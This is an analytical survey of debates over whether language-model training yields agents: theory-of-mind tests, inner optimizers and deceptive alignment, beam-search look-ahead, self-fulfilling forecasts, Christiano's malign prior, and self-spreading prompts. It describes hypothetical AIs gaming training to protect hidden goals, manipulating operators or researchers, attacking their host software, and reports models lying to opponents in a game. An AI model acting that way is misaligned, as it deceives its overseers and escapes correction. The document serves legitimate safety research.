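Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, and Sap and colleagues doubted that scale was the most effective remedy. They blamed the training text, because writers leave out what their readers already know and don't record why they chose one wording over another. If someone answers "somewhere in the U.S." when asked where Taylor lives, a listener infers ignorance or reluctance from the missing detail. This explanation directly challenges the pretraining thesis, which depends on the text containing enough clues. In an update from March 2023, GPT-4 reached 79% on the questions about motives but only 59% on those about beliefs.

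Others got better results with different tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski used forty newly written false-belief tasks, which no model could have memorized, and found GPT-4 about level with six-year-olds. It also describes how Tomer Ullman showed that such successes could be fragile. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that a person who finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, but it often failed to change its answer when the bag was transparent.

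Most of these models had been fine-tuned. For models with only next-token training, the best recent evidence is in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). *Language Statistics* tested 41 open models, many of them base models, by comparing the probabilities that each gave to the two locations at the end of a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". In 14 of the 41, these probabilities depended reliably on whether John had seen the book being moved. The best models, which included a base model, were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for a tenfold increase in parameters. Next-token training can therefore produce some of this ability, and more of it in larger models, as Branwen would have predicted, but these fairly small models remained below human level.

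*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which a player must decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask for information or do nothing, depending on who saw what. When they had to choose immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while several newer ones matched the ten human volunteers at judging what others knew. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect, and some lied to opponents to win points. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 also outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. These models have had a great deal of training beyond prediction, so their scores don't show how much of this skill they would have gained from prediction alone.

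### Pretending to plan and planning

In July 2020 Branwen drew a strong conclusion about models that correctly infer an author's goal and use it to choose words: pretending well enough to be an author who is planning "equals being an author who is planning". The idea has some appeal. A student who pretends to do sums but gets every one right is doing sums, and planning, too, is partly a matter of getting results.

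The comparison to a biographer, who can know what Napoleon wanted without wanting it, is an incomplete answer because biographers have lives that Napoleon's aims don't govern. A network continuing one of Napoleon's letters does nothing else. If Andreas is right that inferred intentions drive the text as an author's own would, Napoleon's aims shape all of the network's output until the letter ends.

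But much depends on what "well enough" means. A perfect predictor of a planner would have to get the results of the planning right, but an imperfect one can often produce text that only looks planned. For example, a model can learn to write a fictional detective's announcement that the clues fit together without having fitted any together itself. Authors also often state their plans on the page, where a model can read them. To tell these cases apart, one would have to check whether earlier words really prepare for later ones, which people also debated in the case of rhymes.

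Having a goal requires both planning and changing course when the plan stops working. A salesman who noticed that the word "buy" was driving customers away would stop using it. A model predicting that salesman would stop too, if the text showed what he had noticed. Otherwise it would keep giving "buy" a probability of 0.9 even as real readers left, because it learned that probability from what salesmen write, not from whether their writing led to sales. The model would behave more like the salesman if readers' replies were added to the prompt, since it would then have much the same evidence.

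The network also gives weight to both the salesman and the critic until the text makes clear who is speaking, and it can hardly be trying to sell the vacuum cleaner and warn people off it at the same time. Branwen's equation is most plausible for a long text with one clear speaker. Even then, the goal comes from the text, and the argument gives no reason to expect the network to keep that goal when the next prompt introduces a different speaker.

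## The view that training could produce an optimizer inside the model

A goal that a model picks up from a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed. Some safety researchers worried that training might unintentionally build a more lasting goal into the weights. They argued that, to do well at a hard task, a network might learn to search for good answers by its own standard, which could differ from the one its developers used to train it.

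### Base optimizers and inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. The paper calls it the base optimizer and the loss the base objective. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is an inner optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms, and it scores its options by its inner objective. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta" and refers to a level below the training process.

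This definition concerns how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Most trained networks are like the cap. An image classifier makes few errors because gradient descent found weights that make few errors, and it does not need to search for anything to classify a picture.

An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the base objective because training evaluates only a model's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would do equally well in training but behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. They also compare training to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food and friends and sometimes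 decide not to have children. They warn that this analogy won't survive close scrutiny.

They were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimizer works out what training rewards and does it only to protect its own objective. Their toy example is an agent on a three-by-three grid that runs five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its inner objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs, and the agent knows all this. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three.

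For this to happen, the system must have an objective that extends past the next change to its weights, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A text predictor could learn a lot about training from descriptions in its training text of how people build language models. The lasting objective is harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would most plausibly arise in tasks that require it, such as those where actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. Next-token training on fixed text has no such effects, so GPT-N would have to acquire a lasting objective as a by-product of learning something else.

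### Whether text prediction favors inner optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical reasons to expect inner optimizers in some systems more than in others, and were certain that no system of the time was a dangerous one. Their main reason was variety. Training can either tune a network's responses in advance or produce a network that works out a response when it needs one. In their simplified model, training chooses the amount of inner search *x* that maximizes

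(P − f(x)) / N + x,

where P is the total optimization that training can perform, f(x) is the part of it needed to build a searcher of strength *x*, and N is the number of situations that each require completely different behavior. They measure optimization in bits, and each bit halves the remaining options.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that a searcher of strength 10 uses 200 of them. With ten situations, tuning alone supplies 100 bits for each, while adding the searcher supplies 80 + 10 = 90. With a hundred situations, tuning alone supplies 10 bits for each, while adding the searcher supplies 8 + 10 = 18. Adding the searcher is better when there are more than twenty situations.

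Internet text is about as varied as training data can be, but it doesn't fit the assumption that each situation needs completely different behavior, because spelling and grammar learned from one page help on almost every other page. The argument is stronger for material such as chess problems and logic puzzles, where each new case needs its own solution.

Search can also be a compact way to store a skill. A program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, and training tends to favor simple solutions. Since people often act as optimizers, a network that can reason about people may be able to reuse the same computations to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues noted that modelling people could help with any task whose data people had produced. Predicting human writing is one of the clearest examples of such a task.

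Other conditions make an inner optimizer less likely in GPT-3. Training a network takes far more computation than using it once, which favors working out rules of thumb in advance. A limit on running time also discourages search, and GPT-3 has to finish each prediction in 96 layers. Finally, gradient descent changes the network in small steps, so it can build a search procedure only if the partly built versions already lower the loss, and they may not.

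Memory helps a system search by letting it save partial results, but GPT-3 has no memory beyond the text and what it can compute from that text. In a 2020 forum discussion, one commenter argued that this made little difference, since a deep enough network that can reread the whole history can reconstruct anything that a network with memory would have kept. Another replied with a game in which a player picks a secret number, publishes a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and later has to reveal the number. GPT would have to recover the number from the scrambled version, whereas a network with memory could just keep it. The second commenter soon conceded that putting random bits in the input would solve the problem, because the network could recompute the number from them.

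In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that language modelling, as a task, met every condition for producing inner optimizers. That is a reasonable reading of the conditions on the task, but GPT-3 meets the conditions on the network and the training algorithm much less well.

### Planning as a later stage

On July 26, 2020, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer orthonormal described the GPT models as progressing through developmental stages, with planning still to come. GPT-2 lost track of the plot when it wrote fiction. GPT-3 could follow the plot and write sensible events, but could not plan toward a satisfying ending. orthonormal would have been somewhat surprised if GPT-4 had the same weakness, and would not assume that GPT-N would contain no internal optimizers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, agreed in the comments.

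A trend in the quality of stories doesn't show how the network writes them. A commenter elsewhere on the forums went further than refusing to rule out an optimizer, and outlined an argument that language is so hard to handle without agent-like processing that anyone who sees GPT-N succeed should presume such processing inside it. The commenter was very unsure how much weight this argument deserved. It would apply to any weak learning algorithm that solves a hard problem, so it gives no reason to worry about text in particular.

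### Maxwell's argument from beam search

In September 2020 John Maxwell tried to describe a specific search that GPT might learn and explain why training would favor it. He based it on beam search, a standard method of generating text. A program that always adds the most likely next word can get stuck, because that word may leave only unlikely ways to continue. Beam search instead keeps several partial continuations, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. At each step it extends all of them, multiplies the probabilities of the words in each, and discards all but the most probable few.

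Maxwell's example was a rhyming poem about cheeses. At one point "orange" looks like the best next word, but it is very hard to rhyme. "Marigold" looks less likely but leaves many ways to finish the rhyme, so a beam search would select it.

Maxwell then turned from generating text to training, comparing ordinary GPT with an "amplified" version that runs a beam search, notes which words its best completions begin with, and averages the result with GPT's original prediction. Suppose GPT gives "marigold" a probability of 0.1, and 70% of the completions found by the search begin with it. With equal weighting, the amplified version gives "marigold" a probability of 0.4. If the poem in the training text continues with "marigold", the loss is 2.30 for ordinary GPT and 0.92 for the amplified version. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights toward whatever internal computation gives predictions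 like the amplified ones, and that computation might be a beam search.

Maxwell thought a transformer could plausibly learn an optimizer. Its layers already select earlier results that score highly by some criterion, compute on them and pass them on, which resembles a step of beam search. Beam search also needs fewer sequential steps than most other optimization methods.

Maxwell worried that the network might use this ability for other things. Training text might include a chess problem in which Black has to win in six moves against the best defense. Searching for games that end this way helps predict the printed solution, so training would reward planning that nobody intended. Such a network might also plan in other contexts, or search for ideas that maximize some quality associated with harm. In the worst case, an agent inside the network might look for ways to attack the software that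 runs it, especially if the training text described such attacks.

The argument's weak step is the inference from better predictions to an internal search. Training would also reward a network for learning which words are easy to rhyme, and Maxwell acknowledged that this might usually be easier than learning to search.

### Whether look-ahead would help a predictor

nostalgebraist's comparison of text with weather was a reply to this argument. If a model guesses each word correctly half the time, the chance that it guesses ten in a row is about one in a thousand, so a search that follows its own guesses soon leaves the text that the author actually wrote. nostalgebraist added that "orange" could even be the right prediction, if the author was using the poem to illustrate a dead end. In Maxwell's own post, the next token was an ellipsis.

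Maxwell answered that look-ahead only has to improve the probabilities for the next word, which it can do without predicting later words exactly. This is convincing for rhyme, where knowing how the next line must end helps even if the words leading up to the rhyme are unpredictable. But Maxwell and nostalgebraist agreed that learning to look a few words ahead would probably not lead easily to looking much further in a transformer, as it could in a recurrent network.

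David Krueger raised a more basic problem. A model that already gives every possible next word its correct probability has nothing to gain from look-ahead. Suppose that a text can end in four ways, each two words long:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.3 |
| B2 | 0.2 |

The correct probability for A as the first word is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and for B it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. These probabilities already account for everything that might come later. A beam search of width two keeps both first words, compares the four endings and returns A1, the most likely. If the model raised its probability for A to 0.75 in response, its average loss on the first word would rise from 0.69 to 0.84, because half of all texts would still continue with B.

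Maxwell agreed that look-ahead couldn't improve a perfect predictor, but pointed out that real models are imperfect both during and after training. Krueger had conceded that a network might need something like beam search to calculate the correct probabilities. The argument about an ideal predictor therefore applies only to what look-ahead can add to a finished prediction, not to how the network arrives at that prediction.

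But Krueger's point exposes a problem with Maxwell's amplified model. In the table, B loses only because its probability is split more evenly between two endings. A word that can lead to many equally good lines may therefore score as badly in a beam search as "orange", which leads to hardly any. Adding up all the continuations would not fix this, because the total for each first word is the probability the model gave it at the start. Look-ahead can improve a prediction only by adding something the model's first guess missed, such as the fact that poets avoid words they can't rhyme. nostalgebraist likewise saw no reason to expect the network to divide its work into a first guess and a separate search, since the search would use many parameters for little benefit.

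Maxwell recognized that the fixed number of layers limits how far ahead any such search could go. If each further word took ten layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would allow for nine words at most. A commenter who had trained language models suggested that developers could let a model spend longer on difficult tokens, but thought that this "pondering" would raise the same worry about inner optimizers.

Maxwell also wondered, half in jest, whether OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 offered no beam search because the model was already doing one internally. Others gave the simpler explanation that beam search works for translation, where there is something close to a right answer, but makes open-ended text repetitive.

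### Concepts that cover many words

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI safety, thought that looking ahead would help GPT very often, perhaps at every word, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. But he doubted that GPT did this by beam search. He thought it more likely that GPT used concepts that extend over many tokens, such as the rhythm of a sentence, the idea it conveys or a half-finished familiar phrase. Training would reward both identifying the right concepts and choosing a word that fits them.

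Maxwell classified these as learned heuristics, like knowing which words rhyme, and found them much less worrying because a network could not easily reuse them to plan in an unexpected domain. Byrnes then asked whether a model would count as an inner optimizer if it weighed several directions for a story at once, such as a happy and a sad ending, and chose its next word accordingly. Maxwell replied that inner optimization was probably a matter of degree, and that the important question was whether the same ability would work on other problems.

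Byrnes expected training to produce an optimizer inside the model. He argued that a transformer is built to process several possibilities in parallel and select the best, so it can plan without first developing a separate search module. Almost every subject is useful for predicting text, so he thought the same network would also have learned to compare ways to fix an oil leak. But he did not expect GPT-3 to attack the software around it, because he thought it couldn't come up with the series of new insights it would need to understand its own situation.

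By this point Byrnes and Maxwell disagreed more about how general GPT's mechanism for looking ahead was than about whether it looked ahead at all. A network could have separate tricks for rhymes, grammar and chess, or one procedure that takes any goal and compares ways to reach it. Maxwell thought training might favor a general procedure because it would need fewer parameters than many special ones. That is a reasonable guess, but a general procedure also has to fit into the available layers and predict ordinary text better than the special tricks do, and most predictions in ordinary text need no planning.

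### Changing the training

Maxwell suggested two ways to reduce the incentive for look-ahead. One was to train models like BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. When the next line of a poem is already visible, the model has less need to guess how it will rhyme. Some incentive would remain, for example when the hidden word is a strong player's chess move.

The other approach was to keep next-token training but block updates that make GPT more like its amplified version. In the simplest form, the training program skips an update whenever the amplified model gives the correct next word a higher probability than GPT does. Maxwell also considered penalizing GPT for agreeing with the amplified model, but saw that GPT might then have to run a beam search internally to avoid the amplified model's answers. A later variant balances the updates so that, on average, they move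 GPT neither toward the beam search nor away from it. The most ambitious variant would train a separate system to improve GPT's predictions by any kind of look-ahead, then balance GPT's updates against that system.

All these versions of the second proposal compare predictions, which is a serious limitation if an optimizer is defined by its mechanism. In the cheese poem, the update that teaches GPT that "orange" is hard to rhyme could look the same as one that builds an internal search, and the program would skip both. The commenter who had trained language models expected that a network blocked from imitating beam search would learn another form of look-ahead. Maxwell conceded that some inner optimizers might not look ahead. For example, a network predicting a description of a newly discovered animal might search through possible animals for one that fits the facts so far.

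Krueger thought that preventing inner optimization completely would be very hard and preferred to control what models have an incentive to do, for instance by training on a fixed dataset. He saw little danger in internal look-ahead unless it involved the hardware, people or the outside world. Maxwell replied that even a partial reduction in inner optimization would help, and that incentives alone were not reliable because training is partly random and might produce a capable optimizer with the wrong objective before one with the right objective.

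### Weaker definitions

In 2021 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether an inner optimizer had to carry out an explicit search. He discussed several broader definitions:

- **Control:** The model steers toward an outcome by any effective means, including simple rules like a thermostat's or a stock of memorized moves.
- **Learning:** The model contains a learning procedure of its own. Demski was unsure whether GPT-3's in-context learning was an example.
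- **Represented values:** The model stores an objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to plan.
- **Changed goals:** The model competently pursues a different objective when its circumstances change.

These definitions include systems that could be dangerous without searching, but they can also be too broad. One commenter objected that "control" seemed to cover any capable system. Demski then suggested limiting the term to competent systems that are not myopic in some sense, though he was unsure which. A model that just answered questions, without regard to the effects of its answers, would not count even if its answers were bad.

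Demski also used "deception" more loosely than Hubinger did, for any system that knows more than it reveals. For example, GPT-3 can spell, but it makes more spelling mistakes if the prompt contains some. He proposed training one model to predict which answers people would vote for on question-and-answer websites, then tuning GPT-3 to produce answers that this model rated highly. If GPT-3 became much more helpful, Demski would take that as evidence that it had been holding back knowledge and was closer to being a worrying inner optimizer.

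A commenter replied that a predictor should copy a bad speller's mistakes. Demski accepted that the training objective explained the mistakes, and noted that hidden knowledge doesn't by itself imply inner optimization. An image classifier also contains more information about pictures than its labels reveal. His experiment could therefore have shown how much knowledge GPT-3 contained, but not whether it had an inner optimizer, because a model with extensive knowledge and no internal search might have given the same result.

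### What would have counted as finding one

Hubinger and colleagues warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an inner optimizer, because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers understood little about how networks work. Good rhymes or sound plans in the output would not be enough to show that a network was one. Demski pointed out in 2020 that a network might store the results of a search instead of running one, and that the behavior of such a network could be just as worrying.

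Under the strict definition, researchers would have had to find several candidate continuations inside the network, each with a score, and show that changing a score changed the output as expected from a search. Supporting Maxwell's broader worry required evidence that the same machinery worked on unrelated problems, such as poems and chess. Deceptive alignment required much more, including an objective other than prediction that stayed the same across prompts.

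Maxwell proposed a simple preliminary test of adding beam search to GPT-2 to see whether it predicted real text better. An improvement would show that look-ahead could lower the loss, but not that GPT-2 had learned to do it. If predictions didn't improve, the model might already be looking ahead, or look-ahead might not help.

Maxwell also suggested creating an inner optimizer on purpose. Researchers could train a GPT-style network to list cities in the order of the shortest round trip, using maps on which always going to the nearest city gives a poor route. They would start with easy maps and gradually make them harder. Because rules of thumb work badly on such problems, a network that solved new ones would be a good candidate for containing a real search. Researchers could then test whether changes to training prevented the search from developing.

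## The view that a predictor could start to influence what it predicts

A predictor's guesses cannot change what comes next while it trains on fixed text, but they can after release, because people read them, act on them and may later train the model on the results. Several writers asked whether this could turn an accurate predictor into one that steers events, even if nobody wanted it to.

### Byrnes's safe oracle

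In 2019, a year before GPT-3, Steven Byrnes proposed that developers might build a safe question-answering machine, or oracle, using only self-supervised learning, in which a system fills in hidden parts of its data, as a language model does when it guesses the next word. Users could then ask how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. Byrnes expected the answer to be a cure that worked and that people would want, since the system would have learned about biology and human wishes from what people had written.

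One worry was that a system trained for accuracy would try to get easier data, perhaps by threatening its operators until they fed it files full of zeros. Byrnes replied that gradient descent gives no credit for making the next example easier, an early form of the myopia argument. A commenter worried more about the cure, because finding a cure would take a long search, and a search can turn up solutions that fit the wording of a question but nobody would want.

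Byrnes soon became less confident. The reasoning about gradient descent assumed fixed data, but people might put the system in what he called an interactive environment, where its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. For example, they might ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it named. Suppose pyrite is the more likely answer, but articles about it are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that looks for the most coherent story about its present and future data might answer "hematite" partly because that answer would lead to clearer articles.

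A commenter objected that this would be a mistake in probability. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4, and that it expects one of 100 equally likely articles after "pyrite" but one of only two after "hematite". Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.006, compared with 0.2 for each hematite article. But the probabilities of the 100 pyrite articles still add up to 0.6, so a system with consistent probabilities has no reason to avoid "pyrite". Gradient descent wouldn't teach it to avoid "pyrite" either, since it would penalize the worse guess at the current word.

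Byrnes agreed that the choice would be illogical and that training would not directly reward it. He still thought a practical system might compare a few stories by their rough plausibility. If it learned that a likely event leads to an unlikely one, it should raise its estimate of the second event, but it might lower its estimate of the first. People make this mistake when they dismiss a forecast because its consequences sound bizarre. Byrnes did not know whether transformers would make it too, and hoped someone would test this. The mistake requires no further training, only an expectation that outputs will affect inputs. But it would bias a system toward answers with unsurprising consequences, which is far from a plan to threaten its operators.

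### Forecasts that make themselves true

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company developing a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that the public will act on the machine's predictions, so stocks will rise if it forecasts a rise. Several forecasts might each come true if published, and the machine has to publish one. The characters then argue about whether training the machine to reduce its errors would teach it to take advantage of this.

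A bank run makes the problem concrete. Let p be the published probability of a run, and let f(p) be the probability that a run then happens. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast up to 0.2, which leaves the probability of a run at 0.1. At forecasts of 0.8 or more, everyone rushes to withdraw their money and a run is certain. In between,

f(p) = 0.1 + 1.5 × (p − 0.2).

A forecast is consistent if p = f(p), which means that the published figure is also the true probability. Three forecasts meet this condition:

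| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

How the machine learns determines which of the three consistent forecasts it ends up publishing. Suppose it publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. A forecast that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.25, then 0.175, and settles at 0.1. One that starts at 0.5 rises through 0.55, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.91 to 1. The starting point determines the result, and the machine never compares the three forecasts. Ordinary gradient descent behaves similarly but in smaller steps, because it treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast and moves the forecast toward it.

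If the company instead uses trial and error, testing many forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest loss, it will end up with a forecast of 1, because that forecast makes a bank run certain, which is the easiest outcome to predict. This learning process selects a forecast for its effect on the world.

Such a process can favor a false forecast. Suppose instead that f(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. The only consistent forecast is 0.3, with an average loss of 0.61. Publishing 0.1 lowers the true probability to 0.2 and the average loss to 0.54, even though the forecast is then half the true probability.

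Making a forecast can also prevent the predicted outcome, as when a teacher's warning of failure makes a student work hard enough to pass. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to bring about the outcome or prevent it.

Writers disagreed about whether a predictor would need self-awareness to influence what it predicts. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that the predictor's model of the world might include the predictor itself without treating it as special. That would make deliberate manipulation less likely but would not rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking the same question. Each new answer takes the previous one into account, until the answer stops changing. A capable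 predictor might predict the result of this process and give the final answer immediately.

When the training text is fixed, f(p) is the same for every p, so there is only one consistent forecast and training cannot favor one over another. A model trained this way could still set off a bank run if someone published its forecast, but training would not have selected the forecast for that effect.

### What Byrnes concluded in 2021

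Byrnes made the distinction between prediction and "postdiction" central to *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He described GPT-3's training as postdiction because the word the model has to guess already exists and was probably written years earlier. Training on real predictions, whose outcomes are still open, can reward a system for influencing those outcomes.

Postdiction does not prevent this influence if people secretly act on the model's guesses. Byrnes imagined a model that learns from a stock ticker while its owners watch its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy the stock and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. The model is therefore wrong about falls more often than about rises, and it gradually stops predicting falls. The owners could prevent this by not acting on what they learn,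 or by telling the model what they did so it could learn that their purchases had moved the price.

Byrnes also preferred gradient descent to trial and error. His example was "row-hammering", in which a program accesses memory so intensively that it flips nearby bits. A model might accidentally change the stored answers this way. Trial and error would keep and improve this behavior because it raised the model's score. Gradient descent calculates the effect of each weight only through the intended steps of the program, so it would be as likely to drop the behavior as to keep it.

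He concluded with "slight optimism" that careful developers could stop a predictive component from manipulating the world, but he expected that a whole system that used the component to plan would be dangerous by default.

A commenter replied that training might produce a deceptive inner optimizer just because it was a simple solution, even if nothing rewarded its effects on the world. Byrnes found this plausible for robots trained by reinforcement learning, which have to plan in the real world anyway. He expected that a predictor of existing text, which doesn't have to, would be simpler without that ability and just as accurate. The commenter thought that the skills prediction requires might also let a model plan in the real world, without making it more complex. Byrnes and Maxwell had the same disagreement about how general a predictor's planning would be when they discussed the cheese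 poem.

### Treating outputs as evidence

A predictor can also be misled by its own output while its weights stay fixed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

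Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, following its probabilities. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, when the true probability is one half. This is an error because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on where the prize was and so is not evidence of its location.

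The correction is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which causal theory writes as do(a). In the formula for updating beliefs about a hidden fact θ after an action *a* and an observation *o*, one factor disappears:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The model still learns from what happens after its action, but not from having chosen it.

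Ortega and colleagues compared the two methods in a game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert they modelled picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, only one of its three runs found the best machine. Another never tried it and chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20, and the third mostly played a different wrong machine. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, all three runs played the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds.

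The imitator gets stuck if it counts its own choice as the expert's. Choosing machine 3 then multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 even when it loses.

Language models have the same problem because their own words and the user's enter the context in the same form. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The effect matters when the hidden fact is something real that the model's words cannot change, like the menu. It is harmless in fiction, where a sampled word helps determine who the speaker is, and it shrinks when the context contains good evidence about the hidden fact.

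Correcting this flaw through training is harder. Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done at the same point. A fixed archive of text cannot supply the expert's answers, because it contains only what people did in their own situations. Learning the correction from recorded demonstrations alone remained an open problem. A model with this flaw would stick to its mistakes, which could look like persistence toward a goal, but it would not be trying to make anything happen.

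### Christiano's argument about simulated agents

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that even a theoretically ideal predictor might give influence to agents. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains as a way of assigning a probability to any string of data. It covers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, with each extra bit halving the weight. The predictor discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest. Christiano's argument goes roughly as follows:

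1. A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time, so intelligent life may evolve inside the simulated universe.
2. Some of these beings may want to influence other worlds. They could work out that predictors elsewhere might be using programs like theirs to make important decisions.
3. They arrange for part of their universe to produce the data that such a predictor is likely to receive. Their program goes on predicting correctly and keeps its weight.
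4. At a crucial moment they change the output, and the predictor's users act on a forecast that the beings designed for their own purposes.

The more obvious explanation of the data would describe our own physics and then use many bits to identify the particular camera that recorded it. The beings look only for data that matters to decision-makers, which narrows down the possibilities. If this made their program 10 bits shorter overall, it would have about a thousand times as much weight. Christiano added that they would not have to act reliably. With a thousandfold advantage, acting only half the time would reduce their share of the total weight from 99.9% to 99.8%.

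Michael Cohen objected that the beings could not know what their universe was outputting, because the rule that turns events in the simulation into output has no effect inside it. For every program that outputs a 1 in some situation, an equally short program outputs a 0 there instead. Beings who believed that their simulation would stop if it made a wrong prediction would also have good reason not to interfere.

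Christiano replied that a civilization could guess many output rules and send its message through all of them. Wrong guesses would fail to match the data and lose their weight. A rule that reads one camera on Earth is also arbitrary and complicated, and he thought a civilization trying to be read should be easier to pick out. Swapping 0s and 1s halves the weight of both explanations, so it favors neither.

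Cohen and Christiano eventually compared estimates, though neither had a way to calculate the answer. Cohen's rough figures implied 96 bits for the beings' route, or 81 after a revision, and 30 bits for a program that selected important data directly and contained no beings who could betray anyone. On the revised figures, the direct program has about two quadrillion times as much weight. Christiano expected the beings' route to be simpler, because the beings could deliberately create a pattern that was easy to find.

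Cole Wyeth, who had been skeptical, decided in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) that Christiano's argument was not obviously wrong. The ideal predictor does not start with the assumption that it is part of the world it predicts, which Wyeth thought might leave it open to such an attack. But the argument also requires a simple universe where life evolves fairly early, has enormous computing power and cares about influencing other universes. Wyeth guessed that the prior is not malign in practice, and any machine we could build would have to approximate it.

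In July 2020 a LessWrong commenter applied the idea to GPT-N and suggested that training might produce a model that matches human writing except after prompts that look like requests from people trying to automate AI safety research. Some of its answers to those prompts would manipulate researchers into building an AI with a particular goal, because the network had learned to model agents who wanted that. If the training text contained no such prompts, this difference from human writing would not affect the loss.

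This scenario can occur without feedback from the model's outputs to its training, but only if the network gives weight to these agents. GPT-3, with 96 layers, could not simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve, so a network of that kind would have to arrive at the agents by abstract reasoning. Christiano's argument about short programs does little to show whether gradient descent would find such a network.

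### When model-written text returns to training

The bank run and the stock ticker can change what a model learns only if the consequences of its outputs affect its later training. In the 2020 discussion, another commenter described a gradual version of this. If researchers chose projects based on GPT-N's posts, small differences between likely text and good arguments could mislead the field, and the field's new writing might reinforce the error. The commenter thought researchers were probably good enough at finding the truth to prevent this, unless GPT-N made one plausible approach advance much faster than the others.

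Ortega and colleagues noted in 2021 that the web already contained text by models such as GPT-3. They predicted that a model retrained on large amounts of its own text would only confirm its biases. Whether retraining also strengthens a bias depends on how the text is generated and selected. Suppose a model writes "cheeseburgers" 60% of the time and "tacos" 40%. If developers retrain it on a large, unfiltered sample of its output, it should learn the same proportions. If they generate the text at a temperature of 0.5 each time, which favors likely words, the share of cheeseburgers rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. People who publish only the outputs they like can cause a similar drift.

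The model doesn't prefer cheeseburgers or gain anything from the drift in either case. Developers would reward steering only if they compared models by the results of their influence. For example, they might release several versions, train each on the text that appeared after its release, and keep the one with the lowest loss. That would be the same kind of trial and error that selected the certain bank run, even if every version had learned by ordinary next-token prediction.

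## The view that simulated characters could act as agents

Retraining a model on its own text can make a pattern more common without anyone intending it. In the summer of 2020, the LessWrong post *Agentic Language Model Memes* described a character in the text that would spread deliberately, by persuading readers to copy the prompt that produced it. The copies would help train the next model.

### Prompts that spread themselves

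The argument starts from the collective of agents that a model may learn to imitate, and goes roughly as follows:

1. A strong enough model will imitate the people who wrote its training text, at least superficially, and the prompt determines which of them.
2. Some of the resulting characters may be ill-disposed and clever enough to manipulate readers, as people already do to one another online. This is easier in a conversation, where the reader's replies show what is working.
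3. Such a character persuades a reader to share its prompt, for example on social media.
4. The shared text helps train the next model, which then gives the character more probability.
5. Prompts change as people pass them on, and the versions that spread best become the most common. Over many rounds, this favors characters that are good at getting themselves copied.

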